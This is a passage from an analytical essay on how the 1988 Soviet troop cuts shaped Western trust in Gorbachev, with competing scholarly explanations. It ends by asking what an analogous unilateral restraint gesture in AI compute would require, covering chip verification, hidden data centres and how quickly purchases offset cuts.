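Zanone and Scowcroft both feared that Western voters would relax too soon, whatever Gorbachev intended. The Los Angeles Times commentary on conventional arms, published two days after the speech, explained that the announcement could affect budget debates in Europe and America immediately, but the Soviet tanks would leave later. If parliaments cut spending at once and Moscow then broke its promise, NATO would be weaker than before.

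The agencies had predicted in November that West Germany would be the major ally most open to Soviet initiatives and France the most resistant, with Britain nearly as resistant. West Germany wanted to spend less on defence and feared becoming Europe's nuclear battlefield, so its leaders had reasons to welcome cuts even if they doubted Soviet motives. The agencies did not assume that West Germans would trust Moscow more than the other allies did.

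West Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, urged the West to take Gorbachev at his word as early as February 1987. Chancellor Helmut Kohl was slower. In 1986 he compared Gorbachev's skill at public relations with that of the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels, but in June 1989 he signed a joint declaration on cooperation with Gorbachev in Bonn. Before the Brussels summit, Kohl and Genscher pressed for early talks on short-range nuclear missiles. The allies compromised by agreeing to begin talks only once a conventional arms treaty was being implemented.

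Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister, trusted Gorbachev before he announced the troop cuts, but that trust did not convince her that NATO needed fewer nuclear weapons. She had said in 1984 that she could do business with him, and in November 1988, before the speech, she told American interviewers that East and West were no longer in a cold war. Yet she strongly opposed early talks on short-range missiles and wanted NATO to modernise its own.

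American public opinion was also moving faster than opinion in the White House. The New York Times compared the speech with Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points, and after running a series of columns in February and March 1989 it concluded that the Cold War was over. Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO commander, called the troop cut announcement the most significant step since the alliance was founded. In April George Kennan, the diplomat who had first proposed containing the Soviet Union, told the Senate that it no longer posed a military threat to the United States. By the end of 1989, according to the CIA history, European polls found Gorbachev more popular than any Western leader of the century.

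Gorbachev also wanted to influence Western parliaments and voters, and he succeeded with them much sooner than with presidents. His popularity does not show that the public had assessed the evidence better than Bush's advisers. Few people outside government had seen any count of the withdrawn tanks, and many were tired of the Cold War.

### Was 1989 a lost year?

Critics argue that Bush's caution wasted an opportunity. *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2008) says he lost at least a year of dramatic arms reductions. Gorbachev's aide Chernyaev called his chapter on the period "The Lost Year", and Matlock, who had explained the delay to Yakovlev, called his own "Washington Fumbles". In its documents on Malta, the National Security Archive says the pause delayed both strategic and tactical disarmament by at least two years. The two countries did not sign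 the strategic arms treaty, START, until 1991, and Bush did not withdraw tactical nuclear weapons from American ships until that September. By then Gorbachev had effectively lost the power to carry out his side of a bargain.

The April 1989 estimate supports part of this charge. The agencies told Bush's team that START was one of Moscow's highest priorities and that Gorbachev would probably make further concessions to get it. They thought he might even carry out some of its terms unilaterally if the talks stalled. The administration therefore had good reason to think a deal was available, yet it did not resume the talks until June.

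But the treaty was not ready to sign when Bush took office. Reagan's officials had failed to finish it in 1988, partly because the US Navy objected to limits on its sea-launched cruise missiles. Moscow did not drop its demand about missile defences until September 1989. The review therefore cannot explain the whole delay until 1991. Talks on conventional forces also went ahead in March 1989 and produced a treaty in 20 months, although the agencies had feared the talks might take years.

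Bush's defenders can point out that the Soviet cuts were unconditional. Tanks were leaving Eastern Europe whether or not Washington replied, so every month of waiting gave it more evidence at little military risk. If NATO governments had cut their defence budgets too early, they might have struggled to restore them. Fischer adds that the administration "set a high price for cooperation" and found, to its surprise, that Moscow would accept its terms. That shows that waiting worked as a bargaining tactic, but not that it was necessary for safety.

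The CIA's April 1989 assessment, *Rising Political Instability Under Gorbachev*, gave Bush another possible reason for caution, since a new Soviet leader might abandon Gorbachev's agreements. By the end of the year, Bush's advisers had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same danger. Their later reasoning was better, because a treaty that destroys weapons under inspection protects both sides even if one is hostile or changes leaders. The uncertainty about Gorbachev was therefore a reason to finish START sooner. Scowcroft's position was also partly circular, because he opposed an early summit without progress on arms control while the review was holding up the START talks.

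Bush was right to keep NATO's defences strong until the Soviet cuts were well under way, but he did not need to delay negotiations on a treaty that inspectors could verify. Nobody can know how much sooner the two sides would have signed it if he had not delayed.

In April 1989, some analysts were optimistic, while others warned about what Moscow would do after its economy recovered. The economy never recovered, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so the warning was never tested. The critics therefore go too far when they say that the optimists were "precisely correct".

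### Who believed what, and when

The dates for Scowcroft, and for Bush at Malta, rest on their memoir.

| Date | Who | Position | Belief concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1987 | Genscher | The West should take Gorbachev at his word | Changed aims |
| Spring 1988 | Reagan | The "evil empire" belonged to another era | Changed aims |
| November 1988 | Thatcher | East and West were no longer in a cold war | Changed aims |
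| 7 December 1988 | Reagan | The cuts were a decision, not a proposal | Cuts would happen |
| 7 December 1988 | Zanone | Parliaments already felt less threatened | Smaller threat |
| February 1989 | US agencies | The cuts would make a partly mobilised attack much harder by the early 1990s | Cuts would happen; smaller threat |
| April 1989 | US agencies | Analysts disagreed about long-term Soviet intentions | Changed aims |
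| April 1989 | Kennan | The Soviet Union no longer threatened the United States militarily | Smaller threat |
| 12 May 1989 | Bush | Moscow still had to earn a new relationship | Changed aims, still in doubt |
| June 1989 | Kohl | West Germany could commit itself to cooperation with Moscow | Changed aims, by implication |
| October 1989 | US agencies | The withdrawals were real and would weaken Soviet forces in Eastern Europe | Cuts were happening; smaller threat |
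| Late 1989 | Bush administration | Gorbachev was "for real" but might not last | Changed aims, at least under Gorbachev |
| December 1989 | Bush | Gorbachev was sincerely trying to match words with actions | Promises would be kept |
| From 1990 | Scowcroft | His suspicion of Gorbachev's aims had eased | Changed aims |
| April 1990 | National Intelligence Council | The Warsaw Pact no longer posed a significant offensive threat | Smaller threat |

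## Why they came to believe: the rival explanations

At the start of 1989 Bush was not convinced that Soviet aims had changed, but by the end of the year he thought Gorbachev was sincere. Scholars have offered at least five explanations for this apparent change of mind among American leaders, including one that holds they never really changed their minds. Much of the argument is about timing, because leaders should have changed their minds after whatever persuaded them, whether that was the troop cuts, reforms or summits.

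| What moved American leaders | When their beliefs should have changed |
|---|---|
| Soviet military sacrifices | After the speech of December 1988, and again as the tanks left in 1989 |
| Soviet reform at home | From 1986 on, well before the troop cuts |
| The political danger Gorbachev accepted | When his opponents at home became visible |
| Personal meetings | After summits, and more for leaders than for intelligence agencies |
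| Only the decline of Soviet power | Fear of the Soviet Union fades as it weakens, but doubts about its aims remain |

### The cuts as a sacrifice

Andrew Kydd applies his model of reassurance to Gorbachev in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* and in his 2005 book. In the book, he calls the INF Treaty the first important costly signal of peaceful Soviet aims and argues that later Soviet steps abroad reinforced that signal. The troop cuts fit this account well. Western critics had complained that the treaty left the Soviet advantage in conventional forces intact, and a year later Gorbachev began to give up part of that advantage.

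Evidence from early 1989 supports Kydd on the military threat. By February, before any tanks had left, American intelligence agencies expected the cuts to make a partly mobilised attack much harder. No communist government had yet fallen, so nothing else that happened in 1989 can explain that judgment.

The record supports Kydd much less on the question of Soviet aims. On 22 January Scowcroft said that Gorbachev was "interested in making trouble within the Western alliance" and probably thought a peace offensive was the best way to do it. In February Bush told Congress that the Soviet military machine still served objectives that too often conflicted with American ones. Both men spoke before the withdrawals began, so a defender of Kydd can answer that they had seen only a promise.

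That answer works less well for September. By then about half the promised tanks had left Eastern Europe, yet Bush's 22 September directive on Soviet policy still called for military changes "which can only be reversed at great cost". Kydd could accept this test, but the administration evidently thought the cuts had not passed it. The directive also repeats some of Bush's Texas speech almost word for word, so it may reflect his advisers' views in May better than their views in September.

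Gorbachev's case alone cannot show how often such sacrifices fail to persuade, and earlier ones had failed. In April 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower named a Soviet withdrawal from Austria as one of the acts that would prove Moscow's sincerity. Two years later Moscow signed a treaty and agreed to withdraw. According to Bowen, Eisenhower's officials dismissed the withdrawal as a bargaining ploy over Germany that Moscow could easily reverse. The Western powers also withdrew from Austria, so Moscow sacrificed less than Bowen suggests, but it still met Eisenhower's condition.

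### Reform at home

In *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, Haas (2007) traced when the most important officials under Reagan and Bush changed their assessments of the Soviet threat. He compared those dates with three possible causes: changes in Soviet power, in Soviet foreign policy, and in Soviet ideology and institutions. He concluded that the changes in ideology and institutions fitted best.

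Those changes had begun by December 1986, when Gorbachev released Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and the country's best-known dissident, from internal exile. Over the next two years the government loosened censorship, legalised some private business and let many more people emigrate. In the summer of 1988 a Communist Party conference, which barely discussed foreign policy, approved popular elections at lower levels of government and more independent courts.

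Domestic reform, unlike the troop cuts, can explain why Reagan and Thatcher softened towards Moscow before December 1988. After the Washington summit of December 1987, Gorbachev told the Politburo that his warm reception reflected American interest in his reforms. In 1988 Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, credited the reforms with improving relations. In May of that year Ambassador Matlock read the plans for the party conference and told Reagan that the Soviet Union would never be the same. A few days later Reagan said that the "evil empire" belonged to another era. But by then Reagan and Gorbachev had also signed the INF Treaty, and Soviet troops had started to leave Afghanistan. Some of the most vivid testimony about the effect of the reforms comes from the memoirs of Matlock and of Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, who both wrote knowing how the Cold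 War had ended.

There is a good theoretical reason why reform might come first. Freeing a dissident brings a government much the same benefits and risks whatever its rival does, so the government can do it even when it trusts the rival very little. Withdrawing tanks takes more trust, because the government may suffer badly if the rival takes advantage.

The payoffs in Kydd's game show how strong this effect can be. Let β be the share of a reform's payoff that does not depend on the rival. On that share, a trustworthy government gets 2 for reforming and 1 for refusing, as if the other side had cooperated. On the rest, it gets the usual payoffs. If the rival is certain to exploit it, reforming is worth 2β − (1 − β) and refusing is worth β. Reform is the better choice whenever β is above one half, even with no trust at all. An untrustworthy government gets 1 for reforming and 2 for refusing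 on the independent share. It loses by reforming at any value of β, and would reform only to win trust it could exploit later.

All this assumes that a government's aims at home indicate its aims abroad, but the two can be only weakly related. Economic reform was weak evidence of peaceful intent, since a hostile leader would also want a stronger economy. Freeing Sakharov was better evidence because it did little for Soviet power. Domestic policies also don't have to be liberal to reassure another government. After the 1961 military coup in South Korea, Park Chung-hee reassured Washington by cracking down on communists, because American officials mainly wanted to know which side of the Cold War he was on.

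Bush fits this explanation least well. As vice-president he had watched the reforms from the beginning, but they did not convince him. In May 1989, two months after the first competitive elections to a Soviet parliament, he said that Moscow still had to earn a new relationship.

### The danger to Gorbachev

Bowen argues that officials consider who a signal could hurt. A dictator can stay in power while the population suffers for a failed policy. But if he angers his generals or weakens his control over domestic politics, he risks his own position, and foreign governments have more reason to think he means what he says. If the risk is too great, however, they may expect his opponents to overthrow him and reverse the policy.

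To test this, he listed the known Soviet attempts at reassurance after Stalin's death that met the usual standards for a costly signal. He chose nine, including successes and failures under several presidents. For each, he used archives to establish what Soviet leaders intended, what the president and his most influential advisers already thought of the Soviet Union, and how they interpreted the signal.

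| Kind of signal | American leaders believed it | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control | SALT I (1972), SALT II (1979) | Soviet proposal of May 1955 |
| Troop cuts | 1960, 1988 | 1956 |
| Agreements to reduce tension | Helsinki Accords (1975) | Austrian State Treaty (1955), Basic Principles Agreement (1972) |

"Believed" here means only that American leaders took the signal as a genuine attempt to show peaceful intentions, which they could do while still distrusting the Soviet Union. Bowen classifies 1988 this way. On his account, Bush and Scowcroft understood what Gorbachev was trying to convey, but the signal did not change their view of Soviet intentions, and Bush did not begin to revise his view until Malta.

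The troop cut of 1960 is the closest parallel. Nikita Khrushchev planned to reduce Soviet forces to about 2.4 million and dismiss 250,000 officers. American officials believed the cut was real and knew that he was challenging his own military. The head of the CIA, Allen Dulles, told his colleagues that Khrushchev seemed to have ruled out a general war as deliberate policy. Yet in April the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, wrote that he saw no fundamental change in the threat to Berlin. In May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit planned for that month collapsed. The political risk Khrushchev had taken gained him almost no trust in Washington. Kydd's model can explain this too, because Khrushchev was replacing soldiers with nuclear missiles and a hostile leader might have done the same.

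The evidence for 1988 is weaker than the classification suggests. Bowen quotes no American official who, in the months after the speech, gave the political danger to Gorbachev as a reason to believe him. The officials he cites mostly treated that danger as a reason for doubt. In April 1989, for example, the CIA warned that domestic crises could cause temporary reversals in foreign policy. Bowen also writes that the size and publicity of the cuts forced even sceptical analysts to take them as reassurance, which is close to what Kydd would say. But he overstates the size, putting the number of troops leaving Eastern Europe at 240,000 instead of 50,000.

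His account of Austria has a similar problem. The Soviet military resisted the withdrawal, so the leadership ran a political risk, but American officials either did not notice it or gave it no weight. That may be why the summary table lists no support for his explanation in this case, although he writes that the case fits. Taking a political risk at home can reassure a rival only if the rival knows enough about the leader's domestic politics to see the risk.

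### Meetings and impressions

Keren Yarhi-Milo argues in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) that leaders rely on vivid information, above all their impressions of the other leader, and on what they already believe, while intelligence agencies concentrate on military capabilities. She compared British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. According to Bowen, who draws on her work, Reagan's assessment began to change only in 1987, after he had met Gorbachev several times.

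Personal contact would help explain why Reagan and Bush disagreed about Gorbachev in December 1988, even though both had access to the same intelligence. Reagan had spent many hours negotiating with Gorbachev. Personal contact would also explain why Bush changed his mind at the Malta meeting. On 29 November 1989, days before the meeting, Baker wrote that its purpose was to understand Gorbachev better and probe his thinking, and Scowcroft wanted to dampen expectations.

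But meeting Gorbachev a year earlier had done little to persuade Bush. He heard Gorbachev's case in person at Governors Island on the day of the speech, and then ordered a long policy review. Bowen concludes that the meeting had no independent effect. Malta also took place less than a month after the Berlin Wall opened, so Bush may have arrived half persuaded. In July he had suggested a meeting, and leaders may be more willing to meet a rival when their distrust is already fading.

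The intelligence agencies only partly fit her argument. They counted tanks and regiments, but in April 1989 they also chose liberalisation in Eastern Europe as one of the things to watch, which they would have had little reason to do if they had looked only at capabilities.

### A rival that was only weaker

Sebastian Rosato argues that American leaders never came to trust Moscow. In *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter on the years from 1985 to 1990, he examines how each side judged the other's intentions during several episodes, including the INF Treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the conventional cuts. He finds that both sides were acutely uncertain each time. In his view, neither came close to trusting the other during the last two years of the Cold War. He argues that the United States kept competing for security, while the Soviet Union stopped because it could no longer afford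 to compete.

Much of what American officials said before the autumn of 1989 supports him. As early as 1987, Reagan's national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, said that the Soviets needed more from the Americans than the Americans needed from them. Bush could make his treaty offer of May 1989 without trusting Gorbachev.

The hardest evidence for Rosato to explain is what Thatcher said in November 1988 and what Bush later wrote about Malta. He can reply that Bush was judging one man who might soon lose power, and that neither leader was ready to rely on Soviet goodwill for Western security. How far he disagrees with Kydd depends partly on how much confidence counts as trust. By the standard of Kydd's simplest game, a president who put the probability that Moscow was trustworthy at 0.63 could cooperate and still be acutely uncertain. Rosato has good evidence that American leaders were never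 sure of Soviet aims, but their beliefs could still have changed.

Soviet weakness also does not explain some of Gorbachev's choices. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg 1999) compares two disputes in which Moscow faced a richer country. Gorbachev accepted a united Germany inside NATO but refused to give Japan the Kurile Islands, although Germany mattered more to Soviet security and was no stronger than Japan by traditional measures. Forsberg attributes the difference largely to the trust that had grown between Soviet and German leaders. The comparison concerns Soviet trust in the West, so it cannot show that Washington trusted Moscow, but it weakens explanations based only on power.

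### The autumn of 1989

Events in Eastern Europe in 1989 could also explain why Western minds changed. On 24 August Poland's parliament elected Tadeusz Mazowiecki, the first non-communist prime minister in the Soviet bloc. On 11 September Hungary opened its Austrian border to East Germans who wanted to go west, and on 9 November East Germany opened the Berlin Wall. Moscow had troops in all three countries but did not use them to intervene.

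The Soviet Union's decision to let its allies go was probably stronger evidence that its aims had changed than its withdrawal of some tanks. After seeing where the cuts would fall, the imaginary analyst put the probability that Moscow was trustworthy at 0.56. If she thinks a trustworthy Soviet Union would let its allies go without intervening with probability 0.7, and a hostile one with probability 0.1, her belief rises to 0.90. But Soviet leaders had already decided in 1980 and 1981 that intervening in Poland would do them too much harm. If she therefore thinks that even a hostile Soviet Union would have stayed out half the time, her belief rises only to 0.64. The numbers are invented, but the second calculation shows why someone who believed the Soviet Union was weak could watch the Wall open and still doubt its aims.

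Statements made before the events in Eastern Europe are the safest evidence of what the cuts did by themselves. By 24 August the agencies saw a smaller military threat, Kennan saw none to the United States, and Bush had proposed his treaty. None of them had to believe that Soviet aims had changed, and the public statements of Bush and Scowcroft suggest that those two did not yet believe it. Bush may even have proposed the treaty less because he was reassured than because Gorbachev's popularity in Western Europe had put him under pressure to respond.

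The National Intelligence Council concluded in October that the withdrawals were real. This was after the changes in Poland and Hungary, but the finding probably owed little to them because it rested mainly on observations of tanks and regiments. Bush's opinion of Gorbachev after Malta is harder to attribute to one cause, because by then he had seen the tanks leave, the Wall open and Gorbachev in person.

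### Whether the cuts helped to bring the revolutions about

The cuts may also have persuaded the West indirectly, by helping to cause the events that impressed it more. In the speech announcing the cuts, Gorbachev also renounced the use of force to keep control of Eastern Europe. Reformers and communist leaders there could both conclude that Moscow was less likely to send tanks to suppress reform and keep the leaders in power. Gorbachev had also promised the world a smaller and more defensive army, so sending it into Warsaw or Budapest would have badly damaged his reputation.

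The withdrawals did little to limit the Soviet Union's ability to intervene. When the Berlin Wall opened, 27 of the 30 Soviet divisions were still in Eastern Europe, easily enough to fight unarmed crowds. If the cuts made a difference, it was probably because of what people in the region inferred from them.

The timing is consistent with this but does not prove it. Formal talks between the Polish government and the opposition opened in February 1989, two months after the speech. But the interior minister had proposed such talks in August 1988, during a wave of strikes, so the government had started to give way before Gorbachev announced any cuts. To show that the cuts sped things up, historians would need evidence from the time that Polish or Hungarian politicians took bigger risks because of them, which American estimates cannot provide.

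### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible. Soviet reforms at home could have raised Western trust enough for leaders to take the troop cuts seriously, and the cuts could then have reduced their fear of attack. That would fit Reagan and Thatcher, who warmed to Gorbachev before the cuts. The political danger Bowen describes is one way a signal can be costly in Kydd's sense, since a leader with no real wish for peace has less reason to risk his job for it. Personal contact can explain why two presidents gave the same evidence different weight. Rosato's account contradicts the others only where they claim that Western leaders became confident about Soviet aims, and he could agree that the cuts made NATO safer.

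There is fairly good evidence that the cuts gave Western leaders reason to expect a smaller threat, and that the withdrawals of 1989 showed them Moscow was keeping its promise. There is much less evidence that the cuts alone changed anyone's mind about Soviet aims. Sceptics in the White House were still unconvinced when half the tanks had gone, and people who already trusted Gorbachev did not need the cuts to persuade them.

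It is much harder to say what finally persuaded the sceptics. Washington saw the troop cuts alongside the domestic reforms, and every proposed cause had been at work by the time Bush said he was convinced. Khrushchev's 1960 cut is the closest thing to a test of troop cuts without reforms as deep as Gorbachev's. Washington believed the cut was real but still distrusted Moscow. However, Khrushchev was also building missiles and threatening Berlin, so his failure does not show whether Gorbachev's cuts alone would have persuaded Washington.

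## What would make an AI gesture comparable

A government that wanted to do with AI what Gorbachev did with tanks would first have to work out which features of his gesture mattered. The Soviet record and Kydd's model suggest five:

1. The gesture removes something the rival fears.
2. The rival can see this without having to trust the sender.
3. Restoring what was removed takes long enough for the rival to notice and respond.
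4. A hostile state would be much more reluctant to make the gesture than a peaceful one.
5. The sender can still defend itself afterwards.

Even the Soviet cuts did not fully meet this standard, because the army kept many of the withdrawn tanks and Western analysts never agreed on how reluctant a hostile Soviet government would have been to withdraw them.

### What a rival would fear

NATO feared an attack that began before it could mobilise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the nearest equivalent in AI, a scenario in which the United States, well before anyone else, builds systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. It might then design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, and perhaps even escape nuclear deterrence. Strategists call a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals a decisive strategic advantage.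 Patell and Guest call the worst use of such a lead, threatening another country's survival, "trampling".

They doubt that such an advantage is possible, because the United States would still have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also lists reasons to think that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. But a government that believed its rival could gain such an advantage might start a preventive war to stop it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, but think the risk would be greater if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly.

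The AI equivalent of a forward tank division may be a large concentration of chips that could run automated AI research and so leave a rival little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion" in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and consider it the most plausible path to dominance. A state that dismantled such a site, or let others confirm that it was not using the site for automated AI research, would be giving up something like a forward position. Retiring an old chatbot would be more like discharging soldiers in Siberia, because it would do little to reduce the threat to a rival.

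The comparison is loose, however, because American agencies could estimate how many days the Soviet army needed to prepare an attack, and nobody can make a similar estimate for AI. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, but one of their critics thinks it could take only days or weeks.

### Why an expensive gesture may prove nothing

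Patell and Guest ask which of Quek's four kinds of cost could reassure a rival that expects the United States to gain a decisive advantage. In their model, state A is either restrained or aggressive and sends a signal that costs it m. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c. If B does not attack, A gains its decisive advantage and can exploit it. Exploiting it is worth V to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one.

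Suppose the signal is a sunk cost, and B will attack unless it sees one. A restrained state would accept a cost of up to c to avoid the war. An aggressive state would accept up to c + V, because it also expects to dominate B later. The aggressive state is therefore more willing to make the gesture, the reverse of what Kydd's argument requires. Installment costs fail in much the same way.

Tying hands works differently, since A loses m only if it exploits its advantage. If m is at least as large as V, even an aggressive A leaves B alone, even though B still does not know which type it faces. Reducible costs could have a similar effect through material assets that A would forfeit, and Patell and Guest find such assets more promising than reputation. But V may be enormous, and a sum that looks huge today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. Patell and Guest call this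 the power shift problem.

They also describe a type shift problem, in which an aggressive government may replace a restrained one, or a restrained government's leaders may change once they have overwhelming power. Western analysts had a milder version of this worry in 1989, when they wondered who might succeed Gorbachev.

More ambitiously, a state could make it extremely difficult or impossible to trample its rival, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build only AI systems that cannot design such weapons or that refuse to. Patell and Guest concede that developers do not know how to make systems refuse reliably. The rival would also have to believe that the state had no secret system. Even a compliant system could contribute to ordinary research with military uses, or help to build a successor without the guarantee. Patell and Guest think their measures would probably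 not completely reassure a rival that was sure the United States both wanted to trample it and would gain a decisive advantage.

The case for such gestures is stronger when the government watching them is unsure whether its rival will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the government rates the harm of a preventive war at 10 and the harm of being trampled at 100. If it is certain that its rival will gain the advantage, it will prefer war unless it thinks the chance that the rival would use the advantage is below 10 percent. Now suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that the rival would gain it. It will then avoid war as long as it puts the chance that the rival would use the advantage below 40 percent. A gesture that lowered this last estimate from 50 to 30 percent would prevent war in the second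 case but not in the first.

Patell and Guest restrict themselves to ways in which a state could hold a decisive advantage and credibly promise not to use it. Gorbachev instead gave up part of the force itself, and the withdrawals gave NATO more warning of an attack whatever he intended. Similarly, an AI gesture that made a decisive advantage less likely would protect a rival even if the rival learned nothing about the sender's motives. In the example, lowering the sender's chance of gaining that advantage from 50 to 30 percent would prevent the war just as well.

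### The view that no such trust is possible

Hendrycks and Khoja write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". They say American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Hendrycks had earlier proposed, with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any AI project that endangers their survival. Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks how restraint could build trust.

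The Russian example is convincing about assurances, which are only promises, but it does not show that a rival would learn nothing from watching a state dismantle its largest data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja's own plan also needs some openness, since they want states to verify each other's activities and to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that it looks like an escalation. A state that leaves its data centres exposed gives its rival a remedy that does not depend on trust, though it also makes itself somewhat less secure.

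*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) challenges the pessimists more directly. It argues that the AI race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both are untrustworthy in Kydd's sense and reassurance is hopeless. In a trust dilemma, each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do so. The paper reaches this view by counting the dangers of the race itself, including war between great powers and loss of control over the AI. If governments take those dangers seriously, even an ambitious one has less to gain from racing.

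It is unclear whether governments do take them seriously. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, "at any rate in public". That is weak evidence, because a state that was racing would have reason to hide it.

### Copies, civilian uses and private owners

Destroying a tank leaves an army with one fewer, but a state that deletes an AI model may have kept a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Inspectors who watched the deletion still might not know whether a copy existed. Restrictions trained into a model are also fragile. Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo restrictions made by some of the usual methods. Chips are harder to copy, so compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, is a better basis for a gesture than the models.

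The same chips can serve a hospital, a chatbot or a weapons laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let chips keep running existing services while inspectors checked that nobody used them for prohibited training. One method is to restrict how much data can pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. These chips could run models that answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Such an arrangement would be an AI version of Gorbachev's "clearly defensive" structure, and it would be easier to recognise than his was.

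Civilian uses of AI chips also make the signal harder to read. A tank division was of little use to a Soviet government that did not expect to fight, whereas a peaceful state that shuts down a data centre loses medical research and economic growth. If a peaceful state would be almost as reluctant as a hostile one to give up its chips, doing so is weaker evidence of its aims. Limits on large training runs might distinguish peaceful states from hostile ones better than scrapping chips, because they leave most civilian services running.

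Gorbachev could also give orders to his army, but private companies develop the most advanced AI in the United States. A company's decision to hold back does not bind the government, and the government may need a law or a contract to make companies hold back. Patell and Guest think this matters less than it seems. The Pentagon has already awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They also cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's work, such as its Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A rival with this view may blame Washington for what companies build without crediting Washington when one of them stops. It would want to know that the government could not get the same capability from another company.

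### What outsiders can observe

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. The hardware is easier to count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden data centres with satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and news reports. Scher and Thiergart prefer to follow the chips from the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Their work suggests this division between what outsiders can learn and what they need access for:

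| What the rival wants to check | Evidence from outside | What needs access |
|---|---|---|
| A large data centre | Its buildings, heat and power supply | Whether it holds AI chips, and how many |
| The stock of chips | Factory output and sales | Where the chips are now |
| A training run | Weak clues, such as power use | Records of the work, and tests that repeat part of it |
| A particular model | How the public version behaves | Whether the tested model is the one in use |

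Scher and Thiergart think physical inspection could start immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. They would need less access if the chips securely reported their own location, but in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought such chips were at least two years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as usable now and finds that it has the strongest precedent, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. The most demanding audits, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

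Governments may refuse to let inspectors in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control for years, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. It suggests that AI inspectors could protect trade secrets by checking only randomly chosen chips. A unilateral gesture gives the rival no right to inspect anything, so the sender would have to invite the rival in, as Moscow invited members of Congress in 1989.

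Hendrycks and Khoja say that the data centres behind the most advanced AI are too large and hot to put underground easily. That may be true of a single site, but a state could divide the work among smaller ones. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a state with the chips could hide such a cluster. They also expect that states will be able to train one model across many sites, perhaps at an extra cost of around 30 percent. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that training on that scale under water would be very difficult, mainly because the chips need so much maintenance. Hiding them in ordinary industrial buildings would be easier.

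A rival could therefore see a state close a famous data centre without knowing whether the chips had gone to a warehouse, much as the West lost track of many Soviet tanks once they left their units. The rival would also lack a reliable count of the chips the state started with. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register of the millions of existing AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce agreements through hardware, excludes consumer graphics chips and leaves open whether they could be used to break an agreement.

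### How long a cut in compute would last

AI computing power is growing so fast that ordinary purchases could soon make up for a cut. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading machines has doubled every nine months, or grown about 2.5 times a year. Newer data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, show that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. These data cover new chips, not the total in use, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total will eventually grow at about the same rate.

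As an illustration, suppose a state removes 20 percent of its compute and the rest grows 2.5 times a year. The remaining 80 percent has to grow by a factor of 1.25 to make good the loss:

ln 1.25 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.244 years, or about 89 days.

If the state keeps receiving as many new chips as it would have without the cut, it makes up the loss in about 73 days. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. With that improvement included, the state could train the same models as before the cut after about 40 days.

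The state could also meet its pledge by scrapping its oldest chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance per chip improved about 1.6 times a year. If a fifth of a state's chips were two years older than the rest, scrapping them might reduce its computing power by only 9 percent. Moscow did something similar when it melted down its oldest tanks. A pledge should therefore specify the cut in computing power rather than the number of chips.

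A much larger cut would last longer. At the same growth rate, a state that gave up half its compute would regain it in about nine months. To match the year and a half that destroying the withdrawn Soviet tanks might have gained, it would have to give up three-quarters. Few governments would do that while they still feared a rival, and a cut that large might leave them unable to defend themselves against AI-assisted cyberattacks.

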